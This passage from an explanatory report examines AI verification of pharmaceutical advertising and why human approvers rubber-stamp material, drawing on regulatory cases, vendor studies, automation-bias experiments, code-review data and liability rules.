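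A second checker improved the results. Of the 52 claims that both the LLM and the study's separate checking program accepted, 51 were traceable. But the strict version of that program accepted only about a third of the traceable claims, so a company relying on it would still have to send most of them to a human reviewer.

Results differ a great deal between tasks. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who had GPT-4 Turbo answer eight questions about journal articles and found it 86–98% accurate against answers that people had checked. It also cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. Both models are now old, so newer ones may do better. Wu's finding is about drafting, but it is a good reason to check AI-written copy. People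 also cite sources that don't support their statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) found 46 studies of this mistake, covering 32,000 quotations and references.

LLMs do worse at assessing the quality of the evidence. A medical reviewer deciding whether a trial justifies the claim "more effective than drug B" has to consider whether the trial's design could have distorted its result. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared LLMs with reviewers from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The LLMs reached the same overall verdict as the reviewers 57.5% or 70% of the time, depending on the version of the assessment.

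On the separate parts of the assessment, the LLMs agreed with Cochrane 65% of the time on average, and with another group of human reviewers 74% of the time. The LLMs' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the two groups of reviewers must sometimes have disagreed with each other. Part of the apparent error rate on such questions therefore comes from human disagreement about the right answer.

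### A missing warning about fertility

Comparing an advertisement with the label is a more promising task for AI, because the label is authoritative and the company already has it. Some recent violations look easy to find this way. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) describes an FDA letter of 31 March 2026 about a patient brochure for the cancer drug Alymsys. The brochure named types of cancer but left out the patient groups that the drug is approved for and the chemotherapy that must be given with it. Both are in the label, so a program could list the conditions attached to each approved use and check that the brochure includes them.

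The UK case of AGB Pharma looks similar at first. UK advertisements must carry prescribing information, a short summary of key facts from the label. PMCPA's *Case ruled in breach of Clause 2* (2026) announced in July that the company had left fertility information out of this summary for Adaflex, a melatonin product. Its uses include treating insomnia in children and adolescents with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

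According to PMCPA's full report, *CASE/0719/09/25 Complainant v AGB Pharma*, one section of the label covers fertility, pregnancy and breastfeeding. The prescribing information of November 2023 left out fertility, including a statement that high doses, or use for longer than indicated, "may compromise fertility in humans". A program that compared the two documents section by section would have found the omission.

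AGB Pharma told the PMCPA that it had deliberately left out the fertility warning because the risk was theoretical, based on incomplete animal studies and unsupported by human evidence at normal doses. It also pointed out that the Code's list of required information does not mention fertility.

The PMCPA's Panel accepted that prescribing information is abbreviated, but considered the warning a relevant precaution because young patients might take the medicine for long periods. It also thought that mentioning only pregnancy and breastfeeding could imply that fertility was not a concern. It ruled "on balance" that the omission was misleading, and found that the company had failed to provide required information, failed to maintain high standards and brought discredit on the industry.

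AGB Pharma's omission was easy to find, but the case depended on whether it mattered. AI verification would probably have flagged the omission, and a reviewer would probably have dismissed the flag for the reasons the company later gave. The flag might still have been useful if the reviewer had to record those reasons, because a colleague could then have challenged them during the 16 months the document was in use.

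Prescribing information is meant to leave out most of the label, so a program that flagged every omission would make the missing fertility sentence hard to find among the harmless omissions. Even a health professional can be wrong to suspect that something is missing. PMCPA's *CASE/0702/08/25 NO BREACH OF THE CODE* covers a separate complaint about the mandatory information in an Adaflex booklet and reports no breach of any of the six clauses it lists.

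### Which rules does the software apply?

Some requirements are simple enough to check against a fixed list. pharmaphorum's *Accelerating the Medical, Legal and regulatory (MLR) review leveraging AI* suggests checking for superlatives, prohibited terms, disclaimers, copyright statements and the correct logo. A program can search for all of these, but deciding whether "best" in a sentence about patient care is a claim about the medicine still takes some judgement.

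A less visible problem with longer rulebooks is that the software may not check every rule. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, describe a system they developed at Capital One, an American bank. The bank had 460 requirements that might apply to a marketing email. To save computing time, the software picks the 50 most relevant, and an LLM checks the email against only those.

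Giving the LLM only the 50 chosen requirements reduced the checking by 89%, and those 50 included, on average, 89% of the requirements that applied. The test emails had about ten relevant requirements each, so the software left out roughly one per email, and the LLM could not spot violations of a requirement it never received. The share of relevant requirements included is uncertain because another LLM had decided which ones were relevant.

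Purolea's managers had a similar problem when their AI agent did not mention process validation. A drug company can avoid this problem at this stage by paying for the extra computing needed to check every item against every rule, but more checks create more chances of a false alarm.

### Accurate statements in a misleading video

In February 2026 the FDA objected to an online video for Ozempic, Novo Nordisk's diabetes injection. One actor plays Ozempic, another plays the "other GLP-1s" (the rest of its drug class), and a third says, reading from cue cards, that Ozempic has the most FDA-approved uses in the class. The FDA did not dispute the number of approved uses.

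The FDA objected because it thought the claim would lead viewers to conclude that every adult with type 2 diabetes was a candidate for all of the approved uses, when some apply only to patients who also have heart disease or kidney disease. The full wording appeared on screen, but the FDA did not think this corrected the impression the voiceover gave.

The FDA also saw an implied claim that Ozempic was better than its rivals. The character representing the rivals imitates a bird call, which the FDA took to suggest that those drugs did not deserve serious discussion. The Ozempic character wears a bright orange shirt, while the rivals' character wears a dull grey one. The risk information came after the logo and closing music, and viewers had no cue to expect it.

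Lawyers call this standard the "net impression". According to AGG's *Gimme Shelter* (2026), a law firm's summary of five FDA letters, OPDP considers imagery, placement, tone and framing, and can find a violation even when each element is accurate. *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)* (Levy and Koblitz, 2026) describes a typical example, in which emails to health professionals about Beyfortus referred to "RSV disease", although the approval covers only disease of the lower respiratory tract. The emails also gave the full approved use, but OPDP still considered them misleading.

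Software could have found some of these problems, for example by flagging "RSV disease" as broader than the label or measuring how late the risk information began in the Ozempic video. In a letter about a television advertisement for the Wegovy pill, the FDA objected to an implied claim of superiority, but also to on-screen risk text that did not match the audio. A program could find that mismatch by transcribing the audio and comparing it with the text.

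Testing whether software can recognise an implied claim is much harder. An LLM that processes images could flag the two shirts if asked to look for signs of superiority, but a company needs examples with agreed answers to measure its accuracy. Sidley points to a 2005 letter in which the FDA had no objection to the statement "No other antihistamine is approved to treat more allergies than Zyrtec". A system trained on that letter would probably pass the Ozempic claim, while one trained on the 2026 letters might object to a great deal of humour and colour.

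Sidley is writing for its clients and thinks the FDA's campaign raises constitutional problems, so its account is not neutral. Still, the two letters are hard to reconcile, and anyone building a test would have to choose which one to follow.

Human reviewers face the same uncertainty. If Novo Nordisk put the video through the usual MLR review, its reviewers passed it, either because they missed the implication or because they thought the risk was worth taking. AI may be useful here as an adviser. It could compare a new advertisement with all the published letters and warn if any of them contains an objection to something similar. A warning would give a person reason to look again, though the lack of one would be weak evidence that the advertisement was fair.

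### The Aithena results

William McCully and Hank Du presented a comparison of AI and human reviewers at the Pharma 2026 conference. They founded Aithena, which sells an AI review system. On average, their AI found about 95% of errors and the human reviewers about 70%. In the worst case, the AI found 91% and the humans 37%. The humans were more precise because they better understood the context of an apparent error, but the founders gave no figures for precision.

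The public account of the study is a summary that Reuters Events produced with generative AI from the session's transcript. It describes the study as controlled but omits the number of reviewers, advertisements and errors, and who decided what counted as an error. The study does not seem to have been published as a paper.

The 37% is especially hard to interpret. The summary describes it as the result on reviewers' worst days and attributes it to the limits of human attention under a heavy workload, but it may equally reflect chance variation in a small sample. A reviewer who has a steady 70% chance of catching each error and meets eight errors a day will find three or fewer on about one day in 17.

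Du also said that human reviewers who use AI produce the best reviews. The summary presents this as a result of the study but gives no figure for it. The closest evidence comes from another vendor's small trial of a different task. Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Clinical Data Cleaning*, tested their company's product, Octozi, with ten experienced reviewers of clinical trial data. They created synthetic patient records in which 10% of the data points contained deliberate errors, such as a severity score that did not match the description of a side effect.

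| Who checked the data | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with spreadsheets | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Octozi's software alone | 97.5% | 77.2% |
| Reviewers with Octozi | 88.9% | 93.2% |

Reviewers using Octozi raised far fewer false alarms than either the software or the reviewers alone, but they found a smaller share of the errors than the software did. The comparison is imperfect because each person got through only part of the data in the 30 minutes allowed, but it suggests that people checking the software's flags can dismiss real errors along with false alarms. More than half of what reviewers flagged using spreadsheets was correct data, which contradicts any general rule that people are more precise than AI.

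The benefit of Octozi may be smaller than it looks. Every participant used the spreadsheet first, after a ten-minute briefing, and Octozi second, after a tutorial and a practice session. Some of the improvement could come from experience with the task.

McCully and Du also cited UK breaches to argue that MLR review often fails. According to a Reuters Events summary (also AI-written) of their earlier London talk, two-thirds of breaches come from preventable errors. At the later conference, McCully said that "nearly 75%" of cases involved things that MLR review should have picked up. Neither summary identifies the cases or the period, and the two-thirds figure is paraphrased rather than quoted.

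McCully's category includes missing mandatory information and out-of-date prescribing information, which software might well catch. It also includes misleading claims, which can depend on judgement. AGB Pharma's missing warning would presumably fall into the category too, even though the company had considered including it and decided not to. So the percentage of breaches that better checking could have prevented may be well below 75%.

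### When one flag in four is real

Aithena did not publish its system's precision, so this example uses assumed numbers. A batch of advertisements contains 4,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. The AI finds 95 of the errors but also flags 285 correct claims. Of its 380 flags, 95 are real errors, so its precision is 25%.

At three minutes a flag, a reviewer needs 19 hours to check every flag, and spends more than 14 of those hours on claims that were correct. Checking all 4,000 claims at the same speed would take 200 hours. If reviewers skip the 3,620 claims that weren't flagged, the company saves 181 hours but publishes five errors. If they still check every claim, the flags add up to 19 hours to their work.

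The work is also discouraging, because three out of four flags are false alarms, and the reviewer may well start to dismiss flags quickly. If he or she wrongly dismisses one real error in five, the company corrects 76 errors, only six more than it would expect from Aithena's average human reviewer without AI.

One in four is an assumption, but some real systems have come close to it. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence's (AI's) Role in Literature Screening* tested AI-assisted selection of cancer studies and reported precision of 27% and 34% in two of its three reviews. Choosing relevant studies is a different task from finding errors in advertisements, but both involve looking for a few items among many.

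Precision also falls when the material contains fewer errors. If only 20 of the 4,000 claims were wrong, the same AI would find 19 of them and still raise about 290 false alarms, so only about one flag in 16 would be real. Companies should therefore be careful with precision figures from tests that contain unusually many errors, because the same software would have lower precision on nearly clean leaflets. In the Octozi trial, one data point in ten was wrong, and Purpura and colleagues tested their violation detector on data in which half the examples broke a rule.

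Designers can adjust how many flags a system raises. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* asked the model the same question three times, because an LLM's answers can vary, and flagged a claim unless all three answers were as expected. This catches more doubtful claims but probably raises more false alarms. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, one LLM listed suspected errors in 28 cancer guidelines, a second LLM filtered the list, and the researchers then checked every remaining flag and graded the factual errors by clinical importance. Filtering shortens the list but may remove a real error. Grading would be valuable in advertising too, because a reviewer who is short of time should look at a wrong dose before a missing trademark.

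Unlike the AI in this example, the LLM in *Beyond fabrication* raised few false alarms and missed many errors. It would be pleasant to work with, so a company might not notice how many errors it missed.

### What companies use now

Veeva, whose PromoMats software many drug companies use to manage MLR review, sells two AI tools for it, Quick Check Agent and Content Agent. pharmaphorum's *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR* (2026) reports that Moderna was the first company to go live with AI pre-review agents in PromoMats. These agents check a draft before human reviewers see it, so they add to human review and do not replace it.

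Abhi Basu, who wrote the article and sells a system for managing approved claims, argues that faster review doesn't address the main problem, which is that writers often work from old or unauthorised wording. He also warns that an LLM rewording an approved claim can change its meaning with a single adjective. He wants companies to scan drafts with fixed rules that always give the same result for the same text. That makes sense for doses and required statements, but nobody has such rules for judging balance, and consistent results aren't necessarily accurate.

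Some vendors propose that software do more of the reviewers' work. According to causaLens' *MLR Review Digital Worker*, the company's product checks every claim against approved references, the label and the house style, and flags problems of balance. causaLens says it also resolves clear-cut claims automatically and sends reviewers only the ambiguous ones. A missed error then does more damage, because no MLR reviewer rechecks a claim that the software has wrongly cleared. A UK signatory would still have to examine the finished item, but might not go back to its sources.

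Aithena's founders told the London conference that their pilots had cut total review time by 90%, or about 75 hours per item. Du said most of this came from removing the time that items spend waiting for a reviewer. The estimated time saving on technical review, which includes linking claims to evidence, was 61%. These are the vendor's own figures, and shorter waiting times are weak evidence of how many errors get through.

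pharmaphorum also repeats a forecast that AI will drive 38% of the MLR process by 2028, and attributes it to a focus group of leaders from ten drug companies. The source is Veeva's *AI in MLR* (2026), a survey that the focus group's members carried out among staff at their own companies. It had 101 participants, but only 52 answered this question. The 38% is what those 52 people expect, and the infographic does not define "AI-driven", which could mean that AI checks something first or that nobody checks it afterwards.

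In the same survey, 82% of the 65 people who answered said unsupported claims or missing references were among the problems they most often spent time correcting, and 31% chose incomplete or incorrect safety information. Fair balance appeared only in the "other" answers. AI therefore seems well suited to most of the problems that take up reviewers' time, provided it can recognise unsupported claims more reliably than the LLM in *Beyond fabrication*, which accepted 36% of them.

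## Why do people approve without reading?

Most of what reaches an approver is fine, so someone who approves it after a glance is usually right. This makes rubber-stamping easy to slip into and hard to notice. Some approvers never open the document. Others look at every page but no longer expect to find anything wrong, and they may be unable to tell that they have stopped reading carefully.

Experiments and workplace data point to several causes. People overlook rare errors, lean towards a verdict they have already seen, receive more than they can read, work under targets that reward agreement, and assume a colleague has already checked. The best studies observed doctors and software developers, so their figures apply only roughly to reviewers of medicine advertising.

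### Errors that hardly ever appear

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers simply because cancers are rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case while reading it. They missed 30% of the 50 added cancers.

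Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half of the scans they saw had a cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers. Most of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital were therefore visible to someone who expected to find them. All six readers found seven of the 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should, if anything, have made the readers less careful, so it doesn't explain why they did better.

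Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before saying that one was present. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not measurably change. The analysis did not find that professionals were less affected than novices. The average effect may be overstated, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

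People approve without reading partly because they search less. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there.

One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. MLR reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the effect might be smaller in a drug company than in a laboratory. Checking a leaflet also involves comparing it with other documents, unlike searching a picture.

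If the effect does hold for text, AI verification will make it worse, because the more accurate the software is, the less reason a human reviewer has to expect the errors that remain. In the earlier example of 4,000 claims with 100 errors, the AI finds 95. Once the writers have corrected those, the reviewer is looking for one error in every 800 claims instead of one in every 40.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

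Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it missed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

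| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread most of the wrongly labelled scans. The experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think is from an AI, and it used no real product. A company would also be unlikely to keep using software that was wrong on 12 of 40 items.

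Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors had access to accurate recommendations, and the other half to recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

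Doctors given accurate AI advice scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. It was presumably wider on the three cases with errors, since the average also includes three cases where both groups got good advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, so the errors lowered scores even though reading the advice was optional.

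Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people catch AI errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study, trainee radiologists chose the correct next step in 84.0% of decisions when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was right, and in 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Diagnostic accuracy also fell among early-stage trainees but held steady among advanced trainees.

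*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like checking a leaflet's references. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After recording an answer, they saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

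The sources made the AI's mistakes more persuasive as well. In 48 cases, a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The groups were small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. But a reviewer is in a similar position when the software marks the leaflet's claim of 12 mmHg as supported and shows a matching sentence from the trial. The reviewer has to open the paper to find out whether that sentence refers to the right dose. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently.

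### One approval after another

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published data on habitual approval. Its coding tool, Claude Code, can run commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission first. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That percentage alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a developer who read every one carefully would still approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people were reading, Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

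The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check caught 89% of the same commands. The check is a program that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results in August 2026 to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It has a commercial interest in that decision because customers get more done with fewer interruptions. It reports that business users of the automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them.

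A signatory, by contrast, makes fewer and longer decisions, knows that examining the material is the whole task, and has a professional registration to protect. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that signatories catch 13.6% of errors. Claude Code's users also behave differently when there is more to consider, and reject 39% of the plans that the tool presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people think more carefully about a proposal than about a line of code.

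The design of a review system can lead reviewers to approve less carefully. If they must accept or reject each of a leaflet's ten claims separately, 50 leaflets require 500 decisions, nearly all of which should be approvals.

### More material than reading time

AI also helps companies write faster, which gives approvers more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product.

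In a study of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled by the end of the period. Total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
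| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have handled the extra pull requests by approving them.

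A signatory who has ten hours a week for certification and receives 20 items can spend half an hour on each. If the company had 3.1 times as many items and 1.5 times as many signatories, she would receive about 41 items a week and have less than 15 minutes for each.

While the review load doubled, the share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat, and so did the share that developers later reverted, or undid. The merge rate depends on both the quality of the code and the strictness of the reviewers, so a flat rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping. Careful reviewers would also have approved the same share if the code was as good as before.

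Flat revert rates also don't prove that the reviewers were still reading, because developers revert a change only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo it. The rates may have stayed flat because automated reviewers caught errors that people used to catch, or because developers used AI mainly for safer changes. He and colleagues treat the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that their measures could have missed slower damage.

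Some of the findings are evidence against rubber-stamping. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. A reviewer can also read a change closely and leave no comment. The fall in commented reviews is better evidence of less thorough checking than either flat rate, but settling the question would require knowing which changes contained errors and whether the reviewers found them.

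A drug company faces the same difficulty if it judges its reviewers by how much they approve and how many complaints follow, because people don't complain about a wrong figure they haven't noticed.

Review can become thin even without an ambitious target. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help received no explicit review before developers closed them. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

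### Targets that reward agreement

An employer can also penalise employees for disagreeing with an algorithm. The best-known example involves nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, used it to manage care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the American public insurance programme for older people. Employees were supposed to assess each patient's needs for themselves.

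Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news outlet STAT, obtained the records of a patient named Walter. The algorithm had predicted that she would stay 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that estimate in asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria for coverage. The denial of payment came two days later.

Their later reporting explained why employees might follow the estimate so closely. According to the Online Journalism Awards' summary, *Denied by AI*, NaviHealth pressed staff to keep almost exactly to the predicted stays or be fired. Its overall target was to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

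One percent of a 16.6-day stay is about four hours. The target applied overall, so an employee could in principle approve two more days for a patient who needed them, but colleagues would then have less room to do the same. Employees who thought the algorithm was wrong had to consider whether overriding it would put their job at risk.

UnitedHealth disputes this account and repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. In November 2023, patients' families sued in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used nH Predict to deny claims systematically. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit had no merit and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. STAT's findings rest partly on whistleblowers and tips from employees. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can describe an algorithm as advisory in its policies and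 still punish employees who depart from it.

A drug company could create a milder version of this problem without meaning to. When testing a new AI system, it would naturally track how often reviewers agree with the software. If it then asks individual reviewers to explain a low agreement rate, they will learn to agree. Turnaround targets have a similar effect because a reviewer can approve a claim with one click, but rejecting it means writing a reason, defending it to the marketing team and perhaps delaying a launch.

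There is less experimental evidence on time pressure than one might expect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign that tighter time limits made people more inclined to miss rare targets. However, those limits were seconds per image, which is quite different from the deadline pressure reviewers face in the week before a product launch.

### Counting on the other reviewers

By the time a leaflet reaches the signatory, a medical, a legal and a regulatory reviewer may all have approved it. Each can reasonably think somebody else will catch an error. The medical reviewer assumes the regulatory reviewer has the latest label, the regulatory reviewer assumes the medical reviewer has read the trial, and the signatory sees three approvals and assumes both are true.

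When reviewers rely on one another, they can cancel out the benefit of having several people. One careful reviewer with a sensitivity of 70% misses 30 errors in 100. Suppose that three reviewers each rely on the others and read so lightly that each one's sensitivity drops to 30%. Even if their misses are independent, together they miss 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 errors in 100, which is slightly worse than the one careful reviewer.

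The 30% figure is invented, and none of these studies measured how much less carefully MLR reviewers work when they know that others will check. There is some related laboratory evidence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. In one of them, having two people work together on the same search did not increase the number found.

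AI verification adds another approval to the chain, and people have more reason to trust it than most of the others. At the software company, He and colleagues found that automated review partly replaced human review.

### What a second review adds

Aithena's unpublished averages, a sensitivity of 95% for its AI and 70% for human reviewers, can be used to estimate what the human adds. Of 100 errors, the AI alone misses 5 and the human alone misses 30. If both check the material and their misses are independent, the human misses 30% of the AI's five, leaving 1.5 errors. If the human accepts whatever the AI passes, all five remain.

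In both cases the company's records contain two completed reviews. An auditor could not tell from them whether the second review removed 3.5 errors or none.

Independence here means that the human is just as likely to find an error that the AI missed as one that it caught. This is rarely quite true, because some errors are hard for everyone. A program and a tired pharmacist can both miss, for the same reason, a figure taken from the wrong group of patients in the right trial. The AI and the reviewer may also share a faulty source. If the company's system holds last year's label, both will check the leaflet against it. And if the reviewer works from the AI's list of claims, they are unlikely to notice a claim that isn't on the list.

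In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous commands that the automated check missed were also harder for people to catch. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, though they would have caught about 16 at their overall rate. The testers apparently saw only an ordinary permission request, so they were not copying the software's verdict. If either the person or the program could have stopped a command alone, adding the testers would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

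In the dermatology experiment, doctors answered before and after seeing the AI's answer, so we can distinguish cases that were hard for both the doctors and the AI from cases where the doctors deferred to it. The counts published by Chanda and colleagues imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. On their first attempt, the doctors were wrong in 44 of those 92, or 48%, compared with 27% when the AI was right. After seeing the AI's answer, they were wrong in 61 of the 92, or 66%.

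The table applies those percentages to the five errors the AI misses in the advertising example. It is only an illustration, since answering questions about skin disease is not the same as checking a leaflet. However, the doctors' unaided accuracy of 70.8% happens to be close to the 70% assumed for reviewers.

| How the material is checked | Errors left out of 100 | Reviews on record |
|---|---|---|
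| Human alone | 30 | 1 |
| AI alone | 5 | 1 |
| Both, with independent misses | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both, with shared difficulty as in Chanda and colleagues | 2.4 | 2 |
| Both, with shared difficulty and deference as in Chanda and colleagues | 3.3 | 2 |
| Both, with the human accepting whatever the AI passes | 5 | 2 |

All of these figures hold only if the reviewer acts on every real error the AI flags, and a reviewer tired of false alarms may not do so.

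### When people and AI do better together

The result could also be better than 1.5, because a second check adds most when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Suppose the five errors that the AI misses are all in pictures and layout, like the implied claim in the picture of the man walking his dog. These are not hard for a person to see, so a reviewer who looks at the whole leaflet might find all five.

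Researchers have tested human-AI combinations most often in medicine. There, a doctor with AI usually does better than a doctor without it but does not reliably beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In another, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about treatment and care, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model. A 2026 trial showed doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they had formed their own. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but they did not necessarily outperform the AI alone.

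The dermatology figures fit this pattern. The AI was right in 87.5% of decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who had its help. The doctors corrected 110 of their own errors after seeing its answers but kept many others that it could have corrected, so some of the shortfall came from trusting the AI too little.

Deference to wrong advice can also be uncommon. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those the trial recorded harm because the pathologist adopted the wrong answer. Diagnoses improved more often than they got worse. The result may differ from Dratsch's because these were a real system's occasional mistakes, whereas Dratsch's team planted errors in nearly a third of the later cases. The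 pathologists could also look at the tissue themselves, which is quicker than tracing a claim through a trial report.

AI help sometimes benefits even experienced people. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested AI help in finding a collapsed lung on X-rays. Emergency medicine specialists' performance on subtle cases rose by 42.6 percentage points.

People also do better when they know which of the AI's answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice was wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a reliability score for each case, marked red, amber or green. The researchers calculated this score from the ratings of three other language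 models. The half who saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although with so few participants the true gain could be between about 1 and 14 points.

Whether combining reviewers with software is better can also depend on which mistakes matter more. In the Octozi trial, adding reviewers to the software raised precision but lowered sensitivity, which would be a bad tradeoff for an advertisement that thousands of doctors will read.

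## Who is responsible when the approver has not read the material?

In the UK, the company is responsible for a misleading advertisement whether or not its signatory read it. A signatory who certified the advertisement without reading it could also face action from their employer and their professional regulator. Senior managers can be prosecuted in the UK and the US, though this is rare. The supplier of an AI checking tool is usually liable only to its customer, under their contract.

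Suppose the label for the blood-pressure tablet warns of sudden, potentially fatal swelling of the throat, and the leaflet leaves the warning out. The company's AI tool passes the leaflet and the MLR reviewers rely on the tool. The signatory, who has 40 other items waiting, certifies the leaflet without opening the file. Six months and 20,000 copies later, a family doctor notices the omission and complains.

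| Party | In the UK | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| The company | A ruling under the Code, or action by the MHRA | An FDA letter, or prosecution for misbranding |
| The signatory | Discipline by the employer or the professional regulator | Advertising rules require no such person |
| The signatory's manager | Prosecution, if a senior officer consented to the offence or neglected a duty | Prosecution, if the manager had the authority to prevent the violation |
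| The AI vendor | A claim by the company under the contract | The same, and some largely untested legal theories |

### The company

The PMCPA would not need to find out who read the leaflet, because omitting the warning is a breach in itself. The closest real example is the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/2939/2/17 and AUTH/2940/2/17*, in which Astellas UK and Astellas Europe reported themselves in 2017. Prescribing information for seven medicines lacked required safety information, in some cases for years. For one of them, Flomaxtra XL, the missing side effects included Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction.

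Astellas UK's staff had approved revised versions of the Flomaxtra text, but each time they checked only the passages that had changed, so a warning missing from the first version stayed missing. In November 2016 the approval software issued a routine reminder that the text was due for re-approval, and a signatory noticed the missing warning. The case is evidence both for and against human review, since earlier approvers missed the omission and a later one found it. Software that compared each version only with the previous one would have missed it too.

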